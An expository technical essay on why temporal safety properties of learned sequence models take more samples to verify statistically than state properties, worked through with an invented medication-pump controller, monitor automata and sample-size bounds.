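# Why temporal safety properties are harder to verify statistically than state properties in learned sequence models

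## What it means to check a state and to check a trajectory

A sequence model is a learned system whose output at each step depends on what came before. Examples include language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, recurrent neural networks, which carry a vector of numbers from step to step, and neural controllers that run a vehicle or a pump with some memory of the past. To judge whether such a system is safe, people can inspect it at single moments or follow it through whole runs. When they cannot prove that it is safe, they usually draw random samples and reason statistically from them.

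A model can satisfy a requirement at nearly every state and still break it on a large share of its runs. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, examined a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that writes manufacturing plans, which are sequences of operations such as milling and drilling for a given part. The version trained on 1% of the data, just 78 parts, got 93.5% of tokens right but only 47.8% of complete plans. Similarly, if eleven steps each succeed 93.5% of the time, independently of one another, all eleven succeed about 48% of the time. Accuracy isn't a safety property, but the same arithmetic applies to safety requirements.

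Checking whole runs can also take more computation. Vengertsev and Sherman (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, found that random sampling usually settled properties of single states after exploring a small fraction of a recurrent network, while properties of runs required exploring up to 20% of its computations. Precise definitions of a state, a run, and the kinds of statement one can make about each help explain where such a difference could come from.

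### States and trajectories

The state of a system is everything that determines how it can continue. In a recurrent network, this is the hidden vector. At step t, the network computes a new hidden vector from the previous one and the current input, h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), so two runs that reach the same hidden vector will respond identically to the same later inputs, even if their earlier inputs differed. This lets Vengertsev and Sherman treat a recurrent network as a labelled transition system, which consists of a set of states, the possible transitions between them, and labels showing which basic facts hold in each state.

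In a transformer, the state is the token prefix, meaning all the tokens so far, including the prompt. Spieker and colleagues turn their model into a Markov chain (a random process whose next state depends only on the present state) in which each state is a prefix and each transition appends one token with the probability the model assigns to it. Real models have a limited context window and must drop the oldest token once the window is full. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, showed that any such model is equivalent to a finite Markov chain whose states are the sequences that fit in the window. With a vocabulary of two symbols and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, Zekri and colleagues count about 10^9632 possible transitions, so listing the states is an option only for toy models.

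When a model acts on an environment, the state has to include that environment too. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) verifies a recurrent network together with the environment it acts in. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti) does the same for several kinds of network with memory, in environments that the agents only partly observe.

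A trajectory is the sequence of states s0, s1, s2, and so on in one run. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) call it an execution and treat it as infinite. If a program stops, they repeat its final state forever so that the same definitions apply to runs that end.

Here is an invented example that will serve for the rest of the section. A neural controller runs a medication pump. At every step it receives sensor readings and decides whether to give the patient a dose, and how large. The state consists of the controller's hidden vector, the condition of the patient, and the command that the controller has just sent to the pump. The hospital has two requirements:

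- Every dose is below the limit.
- No second dose comes within six steps of the first. (A dose at step t rules out doses at steps t+1 to t+6.)

"Dose below the limit" is a state property: read the command in one state, compare it with the limit, done. The spacing rule is a temporal property, a condition on a trajectory. A dose of perfectly legal size at step 7 may be fine or may be a violation, depending on steps 1 to 6, and the pump command at step 7 holds no record of those. (The hidden vector might hold one in some form. More on that below.)

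### Almost every state, every state, and order

Three claims about the pump are easy to confuse:

- The dose is below the limit at a randomly drawn state.
- The dose is below the limit at every state of a trajectory.
- The doses along a trajectory keep their distance.

The claim about a randomly drawn state is incomplete without the distribution it is drawn from. We could sample from the states the pump passes through in ordinary use, or draw hidden vectors uniformly from some range, and the pass rates may differ.

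"Below the limit at every state of a trajectory" uses the same test, a comparison of one command with one number, and some of the literature classes it as a state property for that reason. In *Principles of Model Checking*, the standard textbook on checking systems against logical requirements, Baier and Katoen (2008) call a requirement of this form an invariant and say that invariants can be viewed as state properties. This is right for exhaustive checking, because a system satisfies "always below the limit" exactly when the dose is below the limit at every state it can reach. A search that visits each reachable state once can determine whether the requirement holds without considering any run as a whole. The search time grows linearly with the number of states and transitions.

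That equivalence depends on the word "every". Suppose a tester records 1,000 runs of 100 steps each and finds the dose over the limit in 100 of the 100,000 states. The state property then holds in 99.9% of states. The 100 bad states could all lie in one run, or each could lie in a different run, so the share of runs that fail could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. For a tester working from samples, "always p" is therefore a claim about trajectories, even though p is a test on states.

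No test on single pump commands, even an exhaustive one, could express the spacing rule. Baier and Katoen give another rule of this kind, that a cash machine may pay out only after the customer has entered a correct PIN. Spieker and colleagues give one from manufacturing, where a plan must start with exactly one shape-giving operation, followed by any number of refining operations and then any number of finishing operations. A plan can break this rule even if each operation in it is unobjectionable on its own.

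### Safety, liveness and the bad prefix

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided program properties into two classes. A safety property is that something will not happen, and a liveness property is that something must happen. In his example, a producer puts messages into a buffer and a consumer takes them out. One safety property is that the producer never adds to a full buffer. Termination, given correct input, is a liveness property of a program. In a later retrospective, Lamport described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do, and noted that rigorous definitions came only after the 1977 paper.

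Alpern and Schneider gave the definition of liveness now in general use, along with a matching definition of safety. They treat a property P as the set of acceptable trajectories. P is a safety property if every trajectory outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a trajectory in P. Baier and Katoen call that beginning a bad prefix. If a run breaks the spacing rule with doses at steps 3 and 7, the states up to and including step 7 form a bad prefix, because nothing the controller does from step 8 onwards can undo the violation.

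P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has a continuation that lies in P. "Every alarm from the patient eventually gets a response" is one example. If nobody has responded after a thousand steps, a response at step 1,001 would still satisfy it, so no finite recording can refute it. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. "Every alarm gets a response within ten steps" has bad prefixes, such as one where ten steps pass after an alarm without a response. People who test real systems often add deadlines for this reason, since all their recordings are finite.

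Most requirements in practice mix safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so it is reasonable to study the safety part alone. Safety is also convenient to study because a violation happens at an identifiable step, and the recording up to that step is complete evidence of it. But a clean recording of 500 steps shows only that those steps contain no bad prefix, and a violation could still occur at step 501 unless the rule applies only over a fixed horizon of H steps, with H at most 500.

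Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual notation for temporal properties. Four of its operators are enough here.

| Operator | Meaning | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| always p | p holds now and at every later state | always: dose below the limit |
| eventually p | p holds now or at some later state | eventually: the pump gives a dose |
| next p | p holds at the following state | next: no dose |
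| p until q | p holds at each state before one where q holds, and q does come | no dose until a nurse has confirmed the prescription |

"Always" and "eventually" can each be defined using the other, since a run always avoids harm exactly when it does not eventually reach harm. Recent work on language models uses both. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) includes "always" among its path properties, and *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses "eventually" to express the probability that a model reaches a state with a given label. "Until" is a mixed case, and the nurse example has both a safety part (no dose before confirmation) and a liveness part (confirmation comes at some point).

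In LTL, the spacing rule can be written as "always, if there is a dose, then next no dose, and next next no dose," and so on up to six nexts. Its only temporal operators are "always" and "next", and its negations apply only to basic facts. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, cite a result that every formula of this kind expresses a safety property.

### A monitor for the spacing rule

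Every violation of the spacing rule can be detected from a finite prefix of the trajectory, so a monitor automaton can check for it. A monitor automaton is a finite-state machine that reads a trajectory one state at a time and enters an error state once it has read a bad prefix. For the pump, it needs only the error state and a counter, starting at 0, of how many forbidden steps remain.

| Counter before the step | No dose at this step | Dose at this step |
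|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays at 0 | jumps to 6 |
| 1 to 6 | falls by 1 | error |
| error | error | error |

In the run with doses at steps 3 and 7, the counter stays at 0 through step 2 and jumps to 6 at step 3. It falls to 5, 4 and 3 over the next three steps, and then the dose at step 7 puts the monitor in its error state. If the controller had waited until step 10, the counter would have been back at 0 and the dose would have been legal.

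The machine has eight states, one for each of the seven counter values and one for the error. It could instead store a yes or no for each of the last six steps, but that would take 64 combinations, and most of that information is useless once a lock-out is in force. The choice of construction can matter a lot. Kupferman and Vardi showed that an automaton that recognises every bad prefix of an LTL safety formula can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. They also showed that catching at least one bad prefix of each violating run is enough, and that for the formulas people naturally write, an automaton that does this is no harder to build than the ones used in ordinary LTL checking.

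Some rules have no finite monitor. Baier and Katoen mention a vending machine that must never dispense more drinks than customers have paid for. A similar rule for the pump would be that the total given never exceeds the total prescribed so far. Both rules need a counter with no upper bound, but over a fixed horizon the count is bounded, so a finite monitor is sufficient.

Attaching the monitor to the pump creates a larger system, in which each state consists of a pump state and a counter value. Whenever the pump moves to a new state, the monitor reads that state and updates the counter. *Verifying Regular Properties* (Katoen, 2019) gives the theorem that the original system satisfies the safety property exactly when the combined system never enters one of the monitor's error states. This turns the temporal property "no second dose within six steps," which is a condition on the pump's trajectories,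 into the state property "the monitor is not in error," which one can check by looking at a single state of the larger system.

The same construction works for "always below the limit", with a monitor that has two states, fine and error. This rule therefore also needs memory, but only one bit, to record whether any dose so far has been over the limit.

### Why the difficulty moves

Adding the monitor still leaves the problem of obtaining the larger states. If we could easily draw them at random, we could check a temporal property as easily as a state property, by counting how many of the sampled states are in error.

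To check the dose limit, a tester can write down a hidden vector and some sensor readings, compute one step of the network, and look at the dose. This is slightly risky, since the controller might never produce that hidden vector in use. The risk is much greater with the monitor attached, because the tester must also supply a counter value that could occur with that hidden vector. Suppose the tester takes a hidden vector from a patient who has had no medication for hours and pairs it with a counter of 4. The controller may well give a dose, and the monitor will go into error. But no actual run leads to that pairing, so the violation is an artefact. Arbitrary draws could also miss the pairings where the controller really does go wrong, because these may be rare. For example, they might occur only when a sensor cut out just after a dose.

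The dependable way to sample pairings at the frequencies with which they occur is to run the system from the beginning. Once the monitor enters an error state, it stays in error, so the probability that a run of H steps contains a violation (the trajectory failure rate, q) equals the probability that the larger system is in an error state at step H. This is the probability of a state property, but each independent draw of the state at step H requires running the model for H steps and yields a single pass or fail. The earlier states in the run don't count as extra independent draws, since each was generated from the one before.

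Exhaustive methods have a similar problem. According to Katoen, the computation needed to check the combined system is proportional to the size of the original system multiplied by the size of the monitor. A monitor with eight states adds only a modest factor, so the main difficulty is the size of the original system, with its hidden vectors or 10^9632 transitions.

If a transformer's state is the entire token prefix, the state already contains the history, and the monitor's counter can be computed from it. The spacing rule is then formally a state property, with no monitor added. (Once the context window slides, an early dose can drop out of the state, and then the monitor does add information.) Treating the rule as a state property doesn't reduce the work of testing it, because a prefix of 1,000 tokens exists only after something has produced 1,000 tokens, and a prefix that a tester types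 in by hand may be one that the model would practically never write. Whether a property counts as "state" or "temporal" depends partly on how much one includes in the state. The amount of a run that each draw must contain depends less on that choice, and it determines the sampling effort.

### Statistical verification

Statistical verification means drawing random runs, judging each as pass or fail, and inferring a bound on the failure probability. In *Statistical Model Checking*, Legay and Delahaye (2010) score each run 1 if it satisfies the property and 0 if it doesn't, like a toss of a biased coin. One can then use ordinary statistics to bound how far the observed frequency is from the true probability. For the pump, a tester would simulate many runs of H steps with the monitor attached and count those that end in error. The tester might conclude that "the trajectory failure rate is at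 most ε", where ε is the failure probability they are willing to tolerate, and δ is the chance that an unlucky sample makes this conclusion wrong. Smaller values of ε and δ require more runs. Even if every run passes, both stay above zero, so the method never gives a proof.

Legay and Delahaye list the method's few requirements. One must be able to run the system, and each run must reach a verdict in finite time, which a safety property with a fixed horizon guarantees. Every choice in the system must also have a probability. If a patient model allows the heart rate to rise or fall but gives no probabilities, a tester cannot sample runs from it. The system's internals can be arbitrarily complicated. The time that statistical checking takes does not depend on the number of states, so the huge number of states in a language model is no obstacle in itself.

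The same statistics apply whether each draw is a state or a whole trajectory. For equal ε and δ, the number of draws is the same, regardless of model size. Any extra work in verifying temporal properties must come from the length of each draw or from the need to rule out smaller per-step failure rates before a long run counts as safe.

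## How many samples a guarantee over a fixed length needs

Suppose a tester runs the pump controller n times, each time with a new simulated patient, and no run breaks the spacing rule. If the true failure rate were ε or higher, a single run would pass with probability at most 1 − ε, and n independent runs would all pass with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. The tester chooses n so that this probability is no larger than δ:

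(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, or equivalently n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the quotient is 298.07, so 299 clean runs are enough. At δ = 5%, the required number is close to 3/ε for small ε, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − ε) is about −ε. A tolerance of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 clean runs, and 0.01% requires about 30,000.

The 5% is the chance that a controller with a failure rate of 1% or more passes the test. It is not the probability that this controller is unsafe, which also depends on how likely a bad controller was before testing. In *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2010) start from such a prior probability and update it with each run.

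The zero-failure bound is no use once a run has failed. A tester who wants to estimate the failure rate, whatever it turns out to be, can use a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959 and that usually carries the name of Hoeffding, who generalised it. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, derive it in two lines. The probability that the observed frequency exceeds the true one by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), and the same holds for falling short by ε. Giving each direction half of δ leads to

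n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 1% and δ = 5% this comes to 18,445 runs, where ε is now the accuracy of the estimate rather than the tolerated failure rate. The number is large partly because the bound must cover failure rates near 50%, where observed frequencies vary most. Budde and colleagues call the bound sound but inefficient. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution. When no run has failed, its one-sided form is the same as the zero-failure bound. They also found that many tools rely on normal approximations that are wrong more often than the stated δ. This is a serious fault in safety testing, because after 299 runs without a failure the textbook normal interval contains only zero.

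Neither bound depends on the horizon H or the property. The manual for PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, gives the Hoeffding formula for every path property the tool can sample. Both bounds hold for any independent draws that each pass or fail with the same probability. A tester therefore needs 299 independent states to check the dose limit and 299 independent trajectories to check the spacing rule.

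The totals still differ by up to four orders of magnitude. Here they are for ε = 1%, δ = 5% and H = 100:

| What the tester bounds at 1% | Independent draws | Steps of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in a state that the tester can write down directly | 299 | 299 |
| Failures in a run of 100 steps | 299 | 29,900 |
| Failures in a run, inferred from independent single steps | about 29,800 | about 29,800 |
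| Failures after a trigger that occurs in 1% of runs | about 29,900 | about 3 million |

### How long each draw has to be

Legay and Delahaye describe the computational effort of statistical checking as the number of simulations combined with the time each one takes. The property being checked affects the time per simulation. Zuliani and colleagues show how to calculate the necessary run length from a formula whose operators all have time limits. A plain comparison needs no time, an operator adds its limit to the length needed by the formula inside it, and two conditions joined together need the longer of their two lengths. For example, "for the next 94 steps, a dose means no further dose in the following six" needs 94 + 6 = 100 steps, and nothing that happens after step 100 can change the verdict.

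Running 299 trajectories of 100 steps each takes 29,900 steps. Checking the dose limit takes 299 single-step evaluations if the tester can write down states by hand, hence the factor of 100. Much of that difference disappears if each state has to come from a real run.

A tester can stop a run as soon as the monitor enters its error state, which makes bad controllers quick to reject, but a clean run has to continue to the end. In the zero-failure plan every run is clean, so the safer the system, the closer the total number of steps comes to n × H. Properties with no time limit give clean runs no fixed end. PRISM cuts runs off at 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if some of them are still undecided.

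### From the failure rate of a step to that of a run

People often have data on single steps and want a conclusion about runs. If each step fails with probability p, independently of the others, a run of H steps is clean with probability (1 − p)^H, and the trajectory failure rate is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^H.

| Step failure rate p | q for H = 10 | q for H = 100 | q for H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | above 99.99% |
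| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

So a controller that makes one bad step in a thousand breaks its rule in almost one run out of ten when runs last 100 steps. For q to be 1% at this length, p must be about 0.01%. The zero-failure bound for that value of p requires 29,808 independent steps, nearly the same as the 29,900 steps in 299 full runs. The two counts nearly match because, if steps are independent, 299 clean runs of 100 steps are equivalent to 29,900 clean steps.

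Without independence, the union bound still holds: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So q ≤ Hp, where p is the average failure rate over the H steps. At p = 0.1% and H = 100, the bound is 10%, barely above the 9.5% for independent steps. To use this bound instead of running whole trajectories, the tester needs 29,956 independent states to show that p is below 0.01%. If these must be states that the pump reaches in use, each has to come from its own run, stopped at a random step. At an average of 50.5 steps per state, that is about 1.5 million steps. Running 299 whole trajectories takes about one-fiftieth as many steps and needs no assumption about how the steps relate to each other.

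The probability of breaking the rule can vary from step to step. For a safety property only the first violation matters, so let h(t) be the probability that step t breaks the rule, given that steps 1 to t − 1 have kept it. This is called the *hazard* in survival analysis, the statistics of time until failure. The probability of a violation within H steps is then q = 1 − (1 − h(1))(1 − h(2))…(1 − h(H)). This formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent, and the table above is the special case where the hazard is constant.

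Experiments on language models give some evidence that the hazard can rise. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and had them keep a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. When the team replaced the record of earlier turns with a fully correct one, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting value, and it fell further the more errors they planted in the record.

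These two declines affect q differently. The decline under a correct record raises the hazard directly, so a failure rate measured over the first ten steps will be too low for the hundredth. The decline after planted errors changes q only if a harmless error makes a harmful one more likely, because a run whose earlier errors were violations has already failed. Models that reason before answering did not show this second decline.

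*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues the opposite. An error rate of 1% per token would leave only 37% of 100-token answers correct, which the paper considers far too pessimistic. It proposes that a few key tokens account for most of the risk, while the error rate on the others falls to nearly zero. With ten key tokens in a hundred, each wrong 1% of the time, about 90% of answers would be correct. This is a model more than a measurement, but the idea applies well to the pump. A spacing violation is possible only while a lock-out is in force, so H in the formula should be the number of steps at which a violation is possible.

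A similar dispute concerns AI agents on long tasks. The research organisation METR measured how often agents complete tasks of different lengths, where length is the time a human would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found the data compatible with a constant hazard per minute of human work. Under that model, the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are about one seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ord has since dropped the idea and concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

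Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish whether the hazard falls during a task. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, high for some tasks and low for others. Few agents survive long, hard tasks, so the successes at long lengths come mostly from easy ones, and the overall curve looks as if the hazard were falling. Repeated runs on the same task help to distinguish a falling hazard from a mix of easy and hard tasks. In the older of two METR data sets, they count against a falling hazard for all five of the strongest models, given several assumptions that Zhao lists and cannot check. In the newer set, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. For a safety rule over 100 steps, I would therefore test at 100 steps, because extrapolating from 20 requires knowing the shape of the hazard.

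### Steps of one run are not separate draws

A run of 100 steps yields 100 verdicts on the dose limit, so 299 runs yield 29,900. The zero-failure bound assumes independent samples, but steps in the same run are not independent because each state depends on the one before. Putting all 29,900 verdicts into the bound would therefore not justify the conclusion that p is below 0.01%. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a kidney condition that causes the controller to get every dose wrong. A tester who simulates three patients for 10,000 steps each has a 97% chance of including no patient with the condition, and will then report 30,000 steps without a violation.

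The loss depends on how strongly the verdicts within a run are correlated. If any two of them have correlation ρ, then for estimating p, a run of H steps is equivalent to H / (1 + (H − 1)ρ) independent steps. With H = 100 and ρ = 0.1, that is about nine, so the 29,900 steps are equivalent to about 2,700. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to 299. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes the same point about training data. Although longer recordings contain more steps, the error of a model trained on them doesn't generally shrink as H grows, because the steps within a recording depend on each other.

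Runs can also depend on each other if they share a starting point. Zhao cites a count of METR's repeated runs in which 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks are therefore not 300 draws from the population of tasks. For the pump, each of the 299 runs needs a newly drawn patient.

Dependence can make a system safer than its step failure rate suggests. The number of bad steps per run averages Hp over all runs. If a fraction q of runs contain any bad steps, and those runs contain m of them on average, then Hp = qm, and so

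q = Hp / m.

This explains the range of 0.1% to 10% in the earlier example of 1,000 recorded runs, where m could be anything from 100 down to 1. A controller that fails for long stretches with a few patients has a much lower trajectory failure rate than one that spreads the same number of bad steps over many patients. For the first controller, multiplying p by H overstates the trajectory failure rate, possibly by a factor of 100.

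A tester can learn m only from runs that failed, and a clean test contains none. Clustering lowers q for a given p, but showing that q is below 1% still takes 299 clean trajectories.

### Rules that most runs never put to the test

Many temporal rules have the form "after a, never b". Suppose the pump must never raise the dose after a sensor alarm, and an alarm sounds in 1% of runs. The other 99% satisfy the rule no matter what the controller would have done after an alarm. These passes are vacuous, and a simple count doesn't separate them from passes in runs where an alarm sounded.

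In 299 runs, the tester can expect about three alarms and has a 5% chance of seeing none. A controller that wrongly raises the dose after half of all alarms would fail in 0.5% of runs and have a 22% chance of passing all 299. A clean result does support the claim that at most 1% of runs break the rule, but this was already true before testing because only 1% of runs have an alarm.

The hospital presumably wants a bound on failures *per alarm*. For that, the tester needs 299 trajectories in which an alarm sounds, so it has to sample about 29,900 trajectories in total, or three million steps. If the alarm sounds in one trajectory out of a thousand, the tester needs thirty million steps.

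State properties can have conditions too, such as "if the alarm is on, the dose is at most half the limit", but the tester can often write a state by hand with the alarm on. For the temporal rule, the tester can try starting each run at the moment of an alarm, which brings the number of runs back to 299. This works only if the hidden vectors and patient conditions at the start are distributed as they are when real alarms occur. Otherwise the test bounds the failure rate for alarms that the tester made up. A report of "299 passes" is hard to interpret unless it also gives the number of runs in which the trigger occurred.

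A guarantee needs even more samples when a violation requires several events in a particular order. Suppose a double dose happens only if a sensor drops out, then an alarm sounds, and then a nurse overrides the lock-out. If each event occurs in 10% of runs, independently and in random order, 29 runs give a 95% chance of seeing a given event at least once. The full sequence occurs in only one run out of 6,000, so a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 18,000 runs. Independence may be a poor assumption here, since a sensor that drops out may well set off the alarm, which would make the sequence much more common.

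A guarantee doesn't need more samples just because a failure is rare. An event that occurs in one run out of 6,000 cannot by itself raise the failure rate above 1%, so a tester who accepts a 1% failure rate can ignore it. It matters when the harm is grave or the system is widely used. A manufacturer whose pumps perform 100,000 runs a day would see such an event about 17 times a day, and would need a tolerance far below 1%. Special methods for simulating rare events exist for such cases.

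### Stopping early

The zero-failure plan often rejects good systems. A controller with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 runs. A plan with 628 runs that allows up to two failures rejects that controller less than 3% of the time and still passes one with a 1% failure rate at most 5% of the time, but it needs more than twice as many runs.

Sequential testing somewhat reduces the number of samples needed. Younes and Simmons, whom Zuliani and colleagues credit with pioneering statistical model checking, used a test by the statistician Abraham Wald that has no fixed sample size. The tester chooses a good and a bad failure rate, here 0.1% and 1%, and after every run divides the probability of the results so far under the good rate by their probability under the bad one. The test accepts when this ratio reaches 19 and rejects when it falls to 1/19, which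 keeps both error probabilities at about 5%.

For the pump, the test accepts after 326 clean runs in a row. Each failure adds about 255 to the number of clean runs needed for acceptance, and the test rejects if two failures occur within the first 185 runs. On average it takes roughly 410 runs if the true failure rate is 0.1% and 250 if it is 1%, compared with 628 for the fixed plan. Legay and Delahaye call the range between these two rates an indifference region, where either verdict is acceptable to the tester.

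The savings have limits. Legay and Delahaye point out that Wald's test becomes a fixed plan if the requirement is that no run at all may fail. It is also unsound to check an ordinary confidence interval after each run and stop when it seems narrow enough. Budde and colleagues warn that this holds even for the Clopper–Pearson interval, because the interval's width depends on the same random results as the estimate. Zuliani and colleagues' Bayesian method also stops when the evidence suffices, and on a model of a fault-tolerant fuel controller it was in some cases several orders of magnitude faster than other ways of estimating a probability. All of these methods reduce the number of draws for both states and trajectories, but they don't shorten the trajectories.

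### Sharing data between runs

So far each trajectory has contributed one bit. If the system is a Markov chain whose states the tester can observe, a trajectory also contains information about every transition in it, and different trajectories can contribute to the same estimate.

Starting runs partway through a possible violation can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a violation requires a sensor dropout followed by a wrong dose, and maintenance records already establish that dropouts occur in at most 1% of runs. Then 299 clean runs that start just after a dropout bound the probability of a wrong dose after a dropout at 1%, and the probability of a violation at 0.01%. Reaching the same bound with runs sampled from the beginning would take 29,956 clean runs. For the method to work, the starting states must include everything that affects the rest of the run, such as a recurrent controller's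 hidden vector, in realistic proportions.

Estimating a whole chain is less attractive when one wants a guarantee. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, present an algorithm that learns to choose actions that satisfy a temporal property. It pools data across trajectories of length T and estimates each transition probability to within ε/(|S|T), where |S| is the number of states. With ten states, T = 100 and ε = 1%, the permitted error is 0.00001, and by the Hoeffding bound a single transition would need some 18 billion visits. Their problem is harder than checking a property, since the algorithm must also choose the actions, and worst-case figures like this are usually far from what happens in practice. But when the task is only to estimate how often a given chain satisfies a property, they too sketch a method that counts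 successful trajectories, and it needs the ordinary Hoeffding sample size.

Tran-Truong and Le (2026) apply the idea to language-model agents in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. Their program sorts the steps of recorded runs into a few clusters, such as planning or reading a tool's result, and counts how often one cluster follows another. It then tests whether the current cluster predicts the next step as well as the last two clusters together. If it doesn't, the Markov assumption fails and the pooled estimate is suspect. On simulated traces from seven agent frameworks, the fitted chains predicted the success rates of held-out runs to within 5.3 percentage points. An error of that size may be acceptable for planning a step budget, but it is too large to establish whether the failure rate is below 1%.

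### Learning results in which the horizon drops out

According to several recent theorems, learning a good model over a longer horizon does not necessarily require more trajectories. These theorems are not about how many are needed to check a finished model, but they are relevant to the belief that errors must multiply with length.

In imitation learning, a learner sees n recorded runs of an expert and tries to copy the expert's behaviour. The older analysis starts from the learner's error rate per step and assumes that any slip can ruin the rest of the run, which multiplies the loss by H. Foster and colleagues instead work with the probability that learner and expert disagree *anywhere* in a run. They show that training with the logarithmic loss, the usual one for language models, controls this probability directly. Suppose a run earns 1 if it keeps a safety rule and 0 if it doesn't, and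 the expert always keeps it. Their bound then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the copy breaks the rule in at most a fraction

8 ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

of its runs, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. H doesn't appear.

The result holds only if the policies the learner chooses from include the expert's and, for this form of the bound, the expert is deterministic. The total reward of a run must stay within a fixed range as H grows. If every step earns its own reward, the number of trajectories needed grows in proportion to H. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, because ln |Π| grows with H if each step has its own parameters.

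In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall stayed flat or shrank slightly as runs got longer. It grew in a task of closing brackets in the right order, which Foster and colleagues attribute to the expert, whose network has to be more complex for longer strings. The number of runs needed can also be large even when it doesn't depend on H. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, choosing among 1,000 policies takes about 8,500 runs, but choosing among all settings of a billion 16-bit weights takes about nine trillion.

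Reinforcement learning, where the learner finds good actions by trial and error, has a similar history. Researchers had conjectured that the number of episodes must grow polynomially with H. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) refuted this for suitably normalised rewards by proving that logarithmic growth is enough. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020) then gave an efficient algorithm whose sample size also grows only logarithmically with H. The algorithm applies to systems with a finite table of states and actions, and its sample size includes a term that grows with the square of the number of states, which makes it unusable for anything the size of a language model.

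The closest parallel to a temporal safety property comes from work on chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. In this work, a single wrong token makes the whole chain count as wrong. Longer chains need not require more data, although *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that this all-or-nothing standard makes it look as if they should. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) had already explained why in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. The model applies the same rule at every step, so there is only one rule to learn. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the amount of data needed does not depend on chain length when the learner sees entire chains. When the learner sees only final answers, the amount can grow with length at almost any rate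 up to linear.

*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reaches the length-independent rate by training several models on random resamples of the data and letting them vote on each token. A single model that fits all its training chains can need more data by a factor of log T, where T is the length of the chain, because it has to be right at every step. Voting only requires most of the models to be right at each step, and different models may err at different steps.

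All these results on chains assume that some available model reproduces the correct chain exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when no available model matches the source of the data. Ordinary next-token training can then produce a model whose error, relative to the best available model, grows in proportion to H. The data contain enough information to avoid this, but the paper shows, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for a simple class of models no efficient algorithm can avoid it entirely. Error can grow even faster when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or dose sizes. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs cases with simple experts in which the copy's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's own data by a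 factor that grows exponentially with H.

It is hard to tell from outside whether the favourable or the unfavourable theorems apply to a given controller, because that depends on whether the training class contained the right behaviour. Testing the finished controller on 299 new full-length runs avoids the question, because the measured failure rate includes the effect of any errors that training amplified along the trajectory.

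## What finite samples can say about behaviour without an end

Every bound so far has needed a horizon. A hospital might prefer a pump that *never* breaks the spacing rule, but even a huge number of clean steps can provide very little evidence of this. A two-state Markov chain shows why. It starts in a safe state, moves to a failed state with probability p at each step, and never returns. It stays safe for H steps with probability (1 − p)^H, which shrinks towards zero as H grows if p is positive. The probability that it stays safe forever is therefore 1 if p = 0 and 0 otherwise.

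| p | Safe for 100 steps | Safe forever | Chance that a million steps reveal the escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.99999% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.99% | 0 | 63% |
| 10⁻³ | 90.5% | 0 | above 99.99% |

With p = 10⁻⁹, a test of a million steps reveals the escape about once in a thousand attempts, and the rest look the same as tests of a perfect chain. Over 100 steps the difference hardly matters, because the two chains behave almost identically. Over unlimited time, the chain with the escape is certain to fail, while the perfect chain stays safe.

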